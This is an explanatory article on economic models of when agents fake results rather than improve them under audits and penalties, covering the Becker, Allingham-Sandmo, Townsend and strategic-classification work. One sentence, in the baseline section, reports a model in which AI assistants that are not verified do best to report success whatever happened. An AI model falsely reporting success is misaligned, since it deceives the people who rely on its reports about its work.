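# Economic models of misreporting versus genuine effort under audit and penalty

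## When does faking a result pay better than improving it?

In economic models of misreporting, an agent produces a result, reports it, and is rewarded according to the report. The agent can raise the report either by improving the result or by lying about it. The agent knows the true result, but the principal, the party that pays for it, sees only the report unless it pays for an audit, which checks the report against the facts. Examples of agents and their principals are taxpayers and a tax authority, loan applicants and a lender who asks about their income, and students and an exam board.

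Models of misreporting belong to the wider economics of law enforcement, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace to Jeremy Bentham's 1789 work on deterrence. They date the field's revival to Gary Becker's 1968 article, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (1974). The article assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker described the origin of the idea in a Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992). Late for a student's oral examination, Becker weighed the chance of a parking ticket and the size of the fine against the price of a parking lot, and left the car on the street. An agent who may misreport makes a similar calculation, but must also consider that faking can itself take effort or money and that auditors make mistakes.

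### A factory and its three options

Suppose a factory must report its emissions to a regulator, which grants a permit worth 100 to any factory that reports emissions below a limit. This factory's true emissions are above the limit. It can install filters, bring its emissions down and report the new figure truthfully, which economists would call genuine effort. It can report honestly that its emissions are too high, in which case it gets no permit and pays no penalty. Or it can leave its emissions where they are and report a figure below the limit, which is falsification.

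Seven quantities determine which option pays best:

- B, the prize, is what the factory gains when the regulator accepts a good report.
- c is the cost of genuine effort, here the price of the filters.
- k is the cost of falsification, such as the time it takes to doctor the readings.
- p, the audit probability, is the chance that the regulator checks a given report.
- d, the detection rate, is the chance that an audit of a false report finds it false.
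- a, the false-alarm rate, is the chance that an audit of a true report wrongly finds it false.
- F, the penalty, is what the factory loses, beyond the prize, when the auditor judges its report false.

Both k and F deter lying, but the factory bears k whether or not anyone checks. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists three possible sources of lying costs: penalties that follow a random audit, resources spent on manipulating the information, and a dislike of lying. Only the penalties depend on an audit, so they belong in F, while the other two belong in k. A manager who hates lying therefore has a high k even if doctoring the readings takes five minutes. Becker allows for such people in his lecture, where he says that many do not commit crimes even when they would profit and nobody would find out.

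Harford's *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (1987), an early formal treatment of the factory case, includes all three options. It assumes separate fines for exceeding a limit and for falsifying the records, as in US pollution law at the time. The firm chooses how much to emit and how much to report. If both fines rise steeply enough, it meets the standard and reports truthfully. If the fine for under-reporting is severe and the fine for an admitted violation is mild, it exceeds the standard and admits it. If the severities are reversed, it exceeds the standard and reports compliance. The firm can also admit part of the excess and hide the rest, a possibility that the simpler model below leaves out.

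### The baseline condition

A factory that improves and a factory that fakes both send in a good report, so both collect B unless an auditor judges the report false. In that event the factory loses the prize and pays the penalty, so its position worsens by B + F. This happens to the faking factory with probability pd and to the improving factory with probability pa. The expected payoffs are therefore:

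- Improve and report truthfully: B − c − pa(B + F)
- Report a poor result honestly: 0
- Falsify: B − k − pd(B + F)

Improving is at least as good as faking when the top line is at least as large as the bottom one. B cancels where it stands alone, and the rest rearranges to

p(d − a)(B + F) ≥ c − k.

Faking pays better than improving whenever the money the factory saves by faking exceeds the extra loss it must expect from audits if its good report is false rather than true.

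This condition combines standard ingredients and does not come from any single paper. The closest model is in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), which studies applicants facing a scoring rule, such as a lender's. Its applicants also improve, abstain or fake, and a caught faker loses the acceptance and pays any penalty. False alarms enter the paper's account of social welfare but not its applicants' payoffs. The difference d − a comes from the law-enforcement literature. Polinsky and Shavell show that mistaken acquittals and mistaken convictions both weaken deterrence, since each narrows the gap between what the guilty and the innocent can expect to pay. In Becker's original formula, a convicted offender keeps the gain and pays only the fine, so F would replace B + F.

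If nobody audits, p and the left side are both zero, so the factory improves only if filters cost no more than faking the result. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a model of personal AI assistants that report on their own work, presents the most extreme case, in which misreporting is free. For any positive bonus, an unverified agent then does best to report success regardless of what happened.

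In a numerical example, the permit is worth B = 100, the filters cost c = 60 and doctoring the readings costs k = 5, so faking saves 55. The regulator audits 10% of reports (p), and its auditors catch 80% of false reports (d) and wrongly reject 2% of true ones (a). For improving to pay as well as faking, B + F must equal 55 / p(d − a), which is 55 / 0.078, or about 705. The penalty F is therefore about 605. With that penalty, improving and faking are both worth about 38.6, compared with 0 for an honest poor report. The factory installs the filters if the penalty is higher than this and fakes the readings if it is lower.

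The penalty is six times the prize because the regulator audits so few reports. An audit works 80% of the time, but a faker still gets away with it 92% of the time, so the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the savings from all the times faking succeeds.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give a smaller example in which only the audit changes. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and a caught fake leaves the applicant at −1, so being caught means a loss of 2. Earning a genuine credential costs 0.6, while inflating a self-reported asset figure costs 0.2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant fakes. If the lender detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the same applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 20%. Two populations with the same costs and opportunities can therefore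 behave quite differently if lenders detect fakes at different rates.

### When improvement costs more than the prize

Suppose the filters cost 110 instead of 60, and nothing else changes. Improvement now loses the factory at least 10 even if auditors never make a mistake, so no penalty on false reports can make it worthwhile. The factory is left to choose between faking and admitting a poor result. Faking is worth 95 − 0.08(100 + F), which falls to zero when F reaches 1,087.5. A penalty of about 1,088 therefore stops the fraud but doesn't reduce emissions.

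| Penalty F | Improve, c = 60 | Improve, c = 110 | Falsify | Best choice, c = 60 | Best choice, c = 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.8 | −10.2 | 87 | falsify | falsify |
| 300 | 39.2 | −10.8 | 63 | falsify | falsify |
| 700 | 38.4 | −11.6 | 31 | improve | falsify |
| 1,200 | 37.4 | −12.6 | −9 | improve | report poor result |

Deterring falsification and inducing effort are, then, different aims. In general a factory for which improvement does not pay stops faking when

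pd(B + F) ≥ B − k.

The false-alarm rate is absent because nobody penalises an honest poor report. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) has nearly the same inequality for a trader who may misdescribe a risky proposal to a risk manager. (The printed version adds the extra cost of preparing a misleading report to the trader's temptation, but the paper's own payoffs imply that it should be subtracted, as k is here.) Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cover both cases with one formula, in which the expected loss from faking must be at least min(c, B) − k. A smaller expected loss is therefore enough to deter an agent that has a good honest alternative.

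In the row for a penalty of 700, a factory with cheap filters improves and a factory with expensive filters fakes, so the regulator receives a good report from both. No factory in this example, whatever its filters cost, would admit a poor result at any penalty below 1,088, because faking is still worth more than nothing. The regulator therefore cannot conclude that emissions are low just because it never sees a bad report.

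Evans, Gilpatric and Liu (2009) argue in *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* that a factory honestly reporting poor results is valuable even if it emits as much as before. People who know that their water is contaminated can avoid or treat it, and early notice of a toxic release speeds up the cleanup.

Measures that reduce emissions can also make firms report less honestly. In the model of Evans and colleagues, a firm pays a tax on the emissions it discloses and a penalty on those that an audit uncovers. Raising the tax, the penalty or the audit probability lowers emissions. But a higher tax also reduces the share of emissions that firms disclose, whereas higher penalties and more frequent audits increase it. If disclosure had no value of its own, the regulator would do best with a tax so high that firms disclosed nothing and paid only fines.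 If disclosure made emissions harmless, the best tax would be zero, and very rare audits would be enough to keep reports truthful.

The same conflict arises in the running example when the regulator charges for reporting a poor result. With c = 110 and F = 1,200, the factory reports its poor result honestly. If the regulator adds a charge of 20 on such a report, honesty is worth −20, improvement −12.6 and faking −9. The regulator presumably meant the charge to encourage cleaner production, but it makes faking the factory's best option again. Raising the penalty to 1,300 makes improvement the least bad option, at −12.8 against −17 for faking, though the factory would rather close down if it could.

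Harford found "a degree of conflict" of this kind, and also a case in which tougher enforcement against under-reporting makes reports more truthful without reducing pollution. Suppose the fine for excess emissions is proportional to the excess, and the firm admits some of it and hides the rest. If the firm cuts its emissions and its report by one unit each, the hidden amount and the risk from under-reporting stay the same, and the firm saves one unit's fine. It keeps cutting until the next cut would cost more than that fine, so raising the penalty for under-reporting or auditing more often doesn't change its emissions. This result depends on the proportional fine. If the fine rises more steeply than the excess, tougher treatment of under-reporting usually reduces emissions too. The result also doesn't apply to the running example, where a penalty on false reports does produce effort when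 filters cost 60. The permit there is all or nothing, so a factory cannot keep the prize while hiding a constant amount of pollution.

### What each parameter does

Changing one parameter at a time shows how each affects the two penalties found above. At the original values, these penalties are 605 for a factory with c = 60 and 1,088 for a factory that cannot profitably improve.

| Change | Penalty at which improving beats faking | Penalty at which an honest poor report beats faking |
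|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 1,088 |
| Prize B from 100 to 150 | 555 | 1,663 |
| Cost of effort c from 60 to 80 | 862 | 1,088 |
| Cost of faking k from 5 to 25 | 349 | 838 |
| Audit probability p from 10% to 20% | 253 | 494 |
| Detection rate d from 80% to 90% | 525 | 956 |
| False-alarm rate a from 2% to 10% | 686 | 1,088 |

More audits, better detection, higher penalties and higher faking costs all make faking less attractive, whether the alternative is improving or honestly reporting a poor result. A higher cost of effort makes faking more attractive to a factory that might have improved, but has no effect on one that never would have. False alarms reduce the advantage of improving over both faking and an honest poor report, because they fall on agents who did the work.

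When a factory cannot improve, a larger prize raises the penalty needed to deter faking, because faking gains more while honesty still earns nothing. When a factory can improve at a reasonable cost, a larger prize lowers the penalty needed, because the factory can win the prize either way but is more likely to lose it if it fakes. A principal who raises the prize therefore encourages effort among factories that can improve and fraud among the rest, and the overall effect depends on how many of each there are.

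Reducing c can bring about real improvement where no penalty could. Suppose the regulator pays 20 of the 110 that the filters cost, leaving the factory to pay 90. A penalty of about 990 then produces real improvement, whereas without the subsidy even 1,088 produced only an honest admission. Estornell, Chen and colleagues, in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, also treat misreporting and genuine improvement as rival strategies, and use audits to steer people from the first to the second. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti credit that work with showing that a principal can benefit from spending part of the audit budget on subsidies for improvement.

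### What the baseline takes for granted

All these numbers assume risk neutrality, meaning that the factory cares only about its average payoff. At a penalty of 605, improving and faking have equal average payoffs, but faking is much riskier. The faker ends up with 95 in 92 cases out of 100 and loses 610 in the other eight. The improver loses 665 in two cases out of a thousand and otherwise ends up with 40. Most people would not be indifferent between the two. A risk-averse owner would prefer to improve, so a somewhat lower penalty would be enough to deter them from faking.

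Harford defends the assumption that firms are risk-neutral by arguing that the risk from breaking pollution rules is small, or that investors can spread it over many holdings. Becker showed that equal percentage increases in the probability of punishment and in its severity have the same effect only on a risk-neutral offender. Someone who likes risk responds more to the probability, and someone who dislikes it responds more to the severity. In the baseline model, too, p and B + F matter only through their product. All the factory needs to know about F is the expected penalty, which is F multiplied by the probability of incurring it.

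Audits must also work as announced. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) obtains truthful reports with random checks at a rate that does not depend on what the report contains. According to the paper, this requires a credible prior commitment to the audit rate, fines that the authority can collect, and a reliable way to verify reports. The factory example needs all three. For instance, if the owners have only 300 to lose, the authority can collect at most 300 of a statutory penalty of 605, and the table above shows that the factory then fakes. Economists call such a cap on an agent's losses limited liability.

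Three families of models relax other parts of the baseline. In deterrence theory, which grew out of Becker's article, the principal chooses both the audit probability and the penalty instead of taking them as fixed. Becker argued there for high fines as a cheap substitute for frequent checks. In models of costly state verification, which go back to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), the chance of an audit can vary with the report. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also allows this, and its principal sets a separate audit probability for each possible report. In models of costly falsification, including Kartik's and Lacker and Weinberg's *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (1989), the agent also chooses how large a lie to tell, and the cost of lying is no longer fixed at k.

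## Can heavier penalties replace more frequent audits?

Since only the product p(B + F) matters to a risk-neutral factory, a regulator that audits less can keep this product constant by raising the penalty. If it audits 10% of reports, the penalty must be 605 for improving to be as profitable as faking. The required penalty rises to about 6,950 if it audits only 1%, and falls to 41 if it audits half.

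Suppose each audit costs the regulator 20. Auditing half the reports then costs 10 per report, auditing 10% costs 2, and auditing 1% costs 0.2. A risk-neutral factory behaves the same way in all three cases. The honest factory's expected loss from false alarms also stays at about 1.4, because its chance of a wrongful penalty shrinks as the penalty grows. The regulator therefore seems to do best by auditing 1% of reports and setting a very large penalty.

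### Becker's argument for rare audits and large fines

Becker made this argument for law enforcement in general. An offender in his model expects a utility of

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is what the offence is worth to the offender and f is the punishment expressed in money. U converts money into utility, a measure of how much the offender values it. Here p is the chance of conviction, which in the factory example is pd. Raising p or f lowers the expected utility of offending, and so reduces the number of offences, O.

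The enforcer then chooses p and f to minimise the total loss to society:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

D is the harm offences do, minus what offenders gain from them. C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the social cost of punishment. pO offenders each suffer a punishment of f, and b converts their loss into a loss for society. For fines, b is about zero because the treasury gains what the offender pays. For prison, it is more than 1 because the prisoner suffers and the public also pays for guards and buildings.

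Risk-neutral offenders respond only to pf, the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. If the enforcer halves p and doubles f, the number of offences, the harm and the social cost of punishment stay the same, while C, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, falls. This works from any starting point, so the loss is smallest when p is close to zero and f is very large. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals severely but caught few of them. More police and judges would have had a visible cost, whereas harsher sentences had no obvious one.

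In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) compare a $4,000 fine at a 25% chance of detection with a $10,000 fine at a 10% chance. The expected fine is $1,000 in both cases, but the second requires much less detection. In their 2005 survey, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, they point out that Becker never formally put an upper limit on fines. With such a limit, his reasoning implies that the fine should equal everything the offender owns.

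It also implies that the enforcer should tolerate some offences that do more harm than good. Suppose an offence does $1,000 of harm and the fine is $10,000, the most anyone can pay. With a 10% chance of detection, people offend only if they gain more than $1,000. If the enforcer lowers the chance to 9%, people who gain between $900 and $1,000 offend too. Each of these extra offences does at most $100 of net harm, and some do almost none, while the enforcer saves about a tenth of its detection work. A small cut like this is therefore always worth making, but larger cuts eventually let through offences that do serious net harm.

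### Attitudes to risk

This exchange of audits for penalties is exact only for a risk-neutral agent. Risk-averse people respond more to a 1% rise in the size of the penalty than to a 1% rise in its probability, and risk-lovers do the opposite. Raising the probability makes the whole loss slightly more likely, while raising the size adds a little on top of that loss. Each further unit of money lost hurts a risk-averse person more than the one before, so the added units hurt more than the average unit, whereas they hurt a risk-lover less.

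The table below gives the penalty at which each of three factory owners, all with wealth of 10,000, is indifferent between improving and faking. The risk-averse owner's utility is the logarithm of final wealth, and the risk-loving owner's is the square of final wealth.

| Audit probability | Risk-neutral owner | Risk-averse owner | Risk-loving owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 40 | 42 |
| 10% | 605 | 583 | 629 |
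| 1% | 6,951 | 4,985 | no penalty is enough |

With frequent audits, the three owners hardly differ because the sums at stake are small relative to their wealth. At an audit probability of 1%, the risk-averse owner stops faking at a penalty almost 2,000 lower than the risk-neutral owner does, while the risk-loving owner keeps faking even if a conviction would take everything. Varying the probability and the fine while keeping the expected fine constant can therefore test attitudes to risk, and experimenters have since tried this on language models.

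Judges commonly believed that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and early estimates for seven US felonies were consistent with this. Becker used the same reasoning to conclude that offenders, on balance, like risk. Eide (1997), in *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, also finds that certainty deters more in most studies, but explains that Becker's conclusion depends on how one writes the model. Becker's offender keeps the proceeds even if convicted. In the model Brown and Reynolds proposed in 1973, an offender starts from existing wealth, adds the gain if the crime succeeds and loses the fine if it fails. Under those assumptions, a stronger response to probability than to severity no longer implies a taste for risk.

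The factory example shows why, since a caught faker loses the prize and also pays the penalty. At p = 10% and F = 605, expected losses from audits are 55 lower for improving than for faking. Doubling p raises this difference to 110, but doubling F raises it only to 102, because the prize at stake stays the same. At p = 50% and F = 41, doubling p again raises it to 110, but doubling F raises it only to 71. A risk-neutral factory therefore responds more to the probability than to the penalty, especially when the penalty is small compared with the prize.

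### How much income to hide

The factory in the example either fakes its report or doesn't, but a taxpayer can also choose how much income to hide. Allingham and Sandmo modelled that choice in 1972 as an investment decision, in which reported income is the safe asset, because the tax on it is known, and hidden income is the risky one. In Sandmo's restatement of the model in *An Evasive Topic*, a taxpayer earns W, pays tax at a rate t on the income she reports, and hides an amount e. If she gets away with it, she saves te. The authority finds out with probability p, and she then pays a higher rate θ on the hidden amount, which leaves her (θ − t)e worse off than if she had been honest.

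She goes on hiding income until the expected benefit of hiding one more unit equals the expected cost:

(1 − p)U′(Y)t = pU′(Z)(θ − t).

Y is her income after tax if the authority doesn't catch her, Z is her income if it does, and U′ is the value to her of one more unit of money. If she hides nothing, Y and Z are equal, so U′ is the same in both cases and cancels. Hiding the first unit therefore pays whenever t > pθ. A very small gamble involves almost no risk, so her risk aversion affects how much she hides but not whether she hides anything.

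For example, suppose her income is 100, the tax rate is 30%, the penalty rate is 60% and her utility is logarithmic. She hides some income whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. At 45% she hides 23, at 40% she hides 47, and below about 29% she hides everything.

If the authority cuts the chance of discovery from 40% to 4% and raises the penalty rate from 60% to 600% of hidden income, the expected penalty rate, pθ, remains 24%. This is below the tax rate, so she still hides some income. But because she is risk-averse, the rarer, heavier penalty reduces the amount from 47 to about 2.5.

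Critics object that the model predicts that almost everyone will evade tax. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, it predicts that people will cheat whenever the chance of discovery is below one half, and realistic audit rates are well below 10%. Sandmo replies that people may overestimate the chance of an audit, and that employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax authority, so a worker who hid them would almost certainly be found out. A guilty conscience would also keep some people honest, because it adds to the right-hand side of the inequality, much as a dislike of lying adds to k in the factory example.

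In the 1972 model, higher taxes can either increase or reduce evasion. They make hiding income more profitable, but they also leave the taxpayer poorer, and Sandmo assumes that people take fewer risks with their money as they get poorer (decreasing absolute risk aversion). In 1974 Yitzhaki resolved the ambiguity by assuming that the authority bases the fine on the evaded tax instead of the hidden income. A higher tax rate then raises the penalty in proportion to the gain, so it affects evasion only by making the taxpayer poorer. The model therefore predicts what Piolatto and Rablen call "a negative relationship between tax rates and evasion".

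In the example with a 40% chance of discovery, suppose the tax rate rises from 30% to 40%. If the penalty stays at 60% of hidden income, the taxpayer goes from hiding 47 to hiding everything. If she must instead pay twice the evaded tax, she goes from hiding 47 to hiding 30. Balassone and Jones (1998) report that many economists found this second result, due to Yitzhaki, counterintuitive and looked for assumptions that would reverse it. Realistic or not, it shows that as the potential gain from lying rises, a penalty tied only to the size of the misstatement deters less, unlike one that grows with the gain.

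### Agents who cannot pay

Limited liability caps what an agent can lose, which sets a minimum audit rate. If the penalty F is capped at 1,000, the regulator must audit at least 6.4% of reports to make improvement as attractive as faking. If the cap is 300, it must audit at least 17.6%. Making an honest poor report as attractive as faking requires more audits, at least 10.8% with the 1,000 cap and 29.7% with the 300 cap.

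Agents also differ in what they can pay. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that the best fine is then generally lower than the wealth of the richest people, and may be lower than most people's. The factory example suggests one reason. Suppose the regulator audits 17.6% of reports because many factories have only 300 to lose. At that audit rate, a penalty of 300 is enough for rich factories too. If the regulator instead fined rich factories 10,000, false alarms would cost an honest one an average of 36 of the 40 it gains by installing filters.

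When fines cannot be raised any further, the law can add prison. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, conclude that the enforcer should raise the fine as far as it can before adding any prison term. If the fine is below its maximum, the enforcer can raise it and shorten the prison term, leaving the offender equally badly off while the public spends less on prisons. Even when the fine is at its maximum, prison is worth adding only if the benefit of preventing more offences outweighs the cost of imprisoning the people it fails to deter.

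Long sentences may also be a poor substitute for detection. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the first years in prison may be the worst, because of brutal treatment and the stigma of having been imprisoned at all, and that people give little weight to years far in the future. If so, making a sentence ten times as long makes it less than ten times as strong a deterrent. An enforcer who did this and cut the chance of detection to a tenth would encourage crime. Cutting detection by less could avoid this, but offenders would then spend more time in prison on average, at public expense.

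### Agents who dislike risk

Becker thought risk aversion strengthened the case for rare, heavy punishment because risk-averse people are easier to deter with it. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, showed that risk aversion can make the best fine less than the maximum. They disagree because Becker's main formula leaves out the discomfort of living with a small chance of ruin, although he allowed that society might mind punishing a few offenders heavily while others went free. Polinsky and Shavell count that discomfort because they add up everyone's expected utility, including that of offenders.

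The risk-averse owner in the table above illustrates their point. Cutting the audit rate from 10% to 1% and raising the penalty from 583 to 4,985 leaves faking just as unattractive. But the fine the treasury can expect from each faker falls from about 47 to about 40, and taxpayers have to make up the difference. If an audit costs 20, the regulator saves 1.8 per report. The lost revenue exceeds this saving only if more than about a quarter of factories go on faking, perhaps because their filters are too expensive.

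Polinsky and Shavell also give a reply to this objection for rules that punish people only when they are at fault. If the threat is strong enough that everyone complies, nobody pays the fine or bears any risk, so the largest possible fine is again best. A penalty on false reports is such a rule, since a truthful factory is not supposed to pay anything.

This reply works only if auditors make no mistakes, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge. With an audit rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a factory that has installed its filters still has one chance in 5,000 of losing both the permit and another 6,950. A risk-averse owner would pay to avoid that risk. The reply also requires full compliance, and owners for whom filters are expensive may still fake compliance.

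A very large penalty may also lower the chance that offenders are punished. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if they think the punishment too harsh. Offenders may also try harder to hide. In the model in *Catch Laffer If You Can* (Distefano and Reito, 2025), a higher fine leads taxpayers to work harder at concealment, and the government collects no more revenue. If a penalty of 6,950 led factories to hide their fraud so well that audits caught 40% of fakes instead of 80%, the regulator would need a penalty of about 14,400 to get the same effect.

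### Small frauds and large ones

If every fraud carries the maximum penalty, the regulator cannot punish a large fraud more than a small one. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) notes that a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal $5,000. Punishment must rise with the offence to preserve what economists call marginal deterrence, the incentive for people who commit small offences not to commit larger ones.

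Stigler proposed marginal deterrence as a better explanation of why punishments have limits than the one in Becker's article, which counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. He asked what evidence there was that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. Marginal deterrence does not require that assumption. It limits the punishment for small offences so that the enforcer can punish large ones more heavily.

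Suppose the regulator in the factory example also grants a larger permit, worth 300, to factories that report still lower emissions. Doctoring the readings costs 5 for either permit. The penalty is at its cap of 1,000, and the regulator audits 6.4% of reports. Faking a claim for the small permit is worth about 39, the same as installing filters, while faking a claim for the large one is worth about 228. The audit rate and penalty that are just enough to deter the small fraud do little to deter the large one, and any factory willing to lie would claim the larger permit.

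Stigler points out that someone who commits n offences, each with a chance p of detection, has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one conviction. A factory that fakes ten reports, each with an 8% risk of detection, has a 57% chance of being caught at least once. If it could gain as much from one large fraud, its risk would be only 8%. Offenders therefore have a strong incentive to commit a few large frauds instead of many small ones, unless the enforcer looks harder for the large ones.

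Stigler's solution is to raise both the penalty and the chance of detection with the seriousness of the offence. If the regulator raised only the penalty, it would have to set it at 4,700 for the large fraud to make that fraud no more attractive than the small one, and a factory with assets of 1,000 could not pay that much. The regulator could instead keep the penalty at 1,000 and audit about 25% of claims for the large permit, while still auditing 6.4% of claims for the small one.

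Becker similarly showed that an enforcer who can choose both the chance of conviction and the severity of punishment will often raise them together when an offence does more harm. In US figures for 1960, he found that the more serious felonies had both higher conviction rates and longer prison terms. Where the chance of conviction is fixed, he accepted Bentham's advice that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be.

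## Which reports should be checked when each check is costly?

A regulator that audits 25% of claims for a large permit and 6.4% of claims for a small one is basing the chance of an audit on the report. If audits are expensive, it can also leave some kinds of report unaudited. Economists first worked out which reports to audit in the case of loans, where the borrower gains by reporting a worse result than the true one.

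### Lending against hidden income

In Townsend's model, an investor finances a borrower whose future income is uncertain. Only the borrower sees the income when it arrives. A check reveals it to the investor without error, but costs the borrower money, for instance in fees to independent auditors.

Before the income arrives, the borrower and the investor sign a contract that specifies, for every possible income, whether there will be a check and how much the borrower pays. The borrower then learns the income and announces whether a check is due. If it is, the investor learns the income too, and the borrower pays the amount agreed for it. If it isn't, the borrower can pay any amount the contract allows for an unchecked income, and so chooses the smallest.

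The borrower will therefore carry out the contract as written only if it meets two conditions. All unchecked incomes must carry the same payment, C, because a borrower with a choice of payments would always pick the lowest. And for every income y that calls for a check, the payment g(y) must satisfy

g(y) + cost of the check < C.

Otherwise the borrower would avoid the check and pay C instead. Townsend shows that any other contract leads to the same payments and checks as some contract of this kind, so it is enough to consider only these.

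The borrower is risk-averse and wants to pay less in bad times, which is possible only with a check. This relief is worth most when income is lowest, so the best contract requires a check for every income below some level and for none above it. Townsend proves this for a fixed cost per check if the investor is risk-neutral, and also for a cost that depends on how much relief the borrower receives. Both proofs need further technical conditions.

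Such a contract resembles a bond, because the borrower owes C however well the business does and pays less only after defaulting and submitting to an audit. It also resembles insurance with a deductible, where policyholders bear small losses themselves and the insurer investigates claims for large ones. Lacker, in *Why Is There Debt?*, likewise explains fixed repayments by the borrower's ability to hide income, which limits how much repayments can depend on that income.

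Gale and Hellwig (1985) show that the best contract in a simple model of borrowing and lending is standard debt, in which the lender receives a fixed sum or, if the borrower cannot pay it, everything the borrower has. For example, suppose income is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the lender must collect 32 on average before paying for audits. A debt of 40 achieves this, and the lender checks the 40% of borrowers who cannot pay in full. If the lender let defaulting borrowers keep half their income, it would have to set the debt at about 53 and check 53% of borrowers. If it took a 64% share of every borrower's income, it would have to check them all. Taking everything in default keeps the fixed sum as low as possible, so fewer borrowers default and need checking. Gale and Hellwig also find that investment is lower when there is a chance of costly bankruptcy than when lenders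 can observe income for free.

### Checking at random

Townsend's contract checks every low report, which is more than honesty requires. Suppose a borrower earns either 100 or 40, and owes 50 in the first case and 20 in the second. A borrower who earns 100 and claims to have earned 40 keeps 80 if nobody checks. If the lender checks and can take everything from a liar, the borrower keeps nothing. Honesty leaves 50. If the lender checks a share q of low reports, a risk-neutral borrower does at least as well by being honest when

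80(1 − q) ≤ 50,

so the lender needs to check only 37.5% of low reports. It never needs to check a report of 100, because nobody gains by pretending to owe more. If half of all borrowers earn 40 and a check costs 8, random checks reduce the average cost of checking from 4 per loan to 1.5.

If the lender checks every low report, a lying borrower is sure to lose everything, when a much smaller risk would be enough to keep them honest. The lender can therefore check a little less often without tempting anyone to lie. Townsend raised this as "a major criticism" of the contract in which every low report is checked. It weakens that contract as an explanation of debt, since courts don't choose by lottery which bankruptcies to examine. Random checks fit other kinds of audit better, and Townsend mentions government audits of banks, companies' checks on their own divisions and tax audits.

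How much the lender saves depends on what it can take from a liar. If the law leaves a caught liar with 30, the lender must check 60% of low reports. If it can collect only the 50 that the borrower owed, a caught liar is no worse off than an honest borrower, so the lender must check every low report. The lender needs fewer checks if the borrower is risk-averse. A borrower whose utility is the square root of money stays honest if the lender checks 21% of low reports. Townsend adds that if there is no limit to how bad ruin is for the borrower, the lender can make the chance of a check as close to zero as it likes, as in Becker's argument for rare and heavy punishment.

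*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) extends the analysis to many levels of wealth, with a risk-neutral principal and agent. In the best schemes, richer agents pay more and face a lower chance of an audit. The loan example has the same pattern if the borrower can also earn 70, and owes 35 in that case. The lender must then check 37.5% of reports of 40, 23% of reports of 70 and no reports of 100.

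Border and Sobel's schemes also give money back after an audit. In the example with two incomes, the lender could demand 30 instead of 20 from anyone who reports 40. A liar who escapes a check then keeps only 70, so the lender needs to check 29% of low reports instead of 37.5%. If a check confirms the report, the lender returns the 30 and adds 5, so an honest borrower with a low income still pays 20 on average. Some reward for honest borrowers who are audited is worthwhile even if they are risk-averse and dislike the uncertainty. When the extra charge is small, the added risk does almost no harm, while the saving on audits is proportional to the charge.

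According to a Caltech magazine article about Border and Sobel's work, the tax authority in their model can set taxes, fines and audit rates, and commit to them in advance. Real tax authorities have less freedom. In the United States, Congress sets the taxes and fines, and the tax authority controls only the audits. Even committing to an audit rate is difficult, because once the threat of audits has made everyone honest, each audit costs money and finds nothing.

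### Checking claims of good performance

Audits should target the reports that an agent could profit from making falsely. For a borrower, who gains by making a result look worse, these are the poor reports. A factory that wants a permit gains by making its result look better, so the regulator should audit good reports and leave poor ones alone.

The baseline example audits 10% of all reports, which wastes audits on factories that admit to high emissions. If 40% of factories admit this, the same number of audits can cover one in six of the remaining reports, which claim low emissions. The penalty needed to make improving a better choice than faking then falls from 605 to about 323.

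*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021) models an agency that decides who receives help by scoring applicants on official records and their own answers, for instance about drug use. Everyone who scores above a threshold gets a benefit worth 1. If an audit exposes a lie, the applicant loses the benefit and pays a fine c. The agency has a limited number of audits and wants to minimize the largest possible gain from lying.

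Their main theorem is that the agency should audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if it passes the threshold but an applicant with the same official records might have failed by answering truthfully. The agency should always audit reports that cannot be true. It should never audit a report that must be true. For example, auditing applicants achieves nothing if everyone with their record qualifies anyway.

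Equal audit probabilities are best because all successful lies win the same benefit. If the agency audited some suspicious answers less than others, applicants would choose the safer lie. If the benefit is 1, the fine is c and the audit probability is p, the expected gain from lying is 1 − (1 + c)p. An agency with ten audits and 40 suspicious reports can check a quarter of them, so it needs a fine of 3, or three times the benefit, to remove the gain. The theorem assumes that lying has no drawback unless it is caught, that audits are always accurate, and that the agency knows how common each type of applicant is.

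The problem is harder if the agency has only k benefits and gives them to the applicants with the highest scores. A lie may then fail because other applicants score higher, so different lies have different values. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best audit policy is computationally intractable in general. If the agency audits all the winners with equal probability, the largest gain from lying is at most 1 − (1 + c)b/k above the lowest that any policy can achieve, where b is the number of audits and c is the fine. With 20 benefits, ten audits and a fine of 1, this bound is zero, and the equal-probability policy removes any reason to lie.

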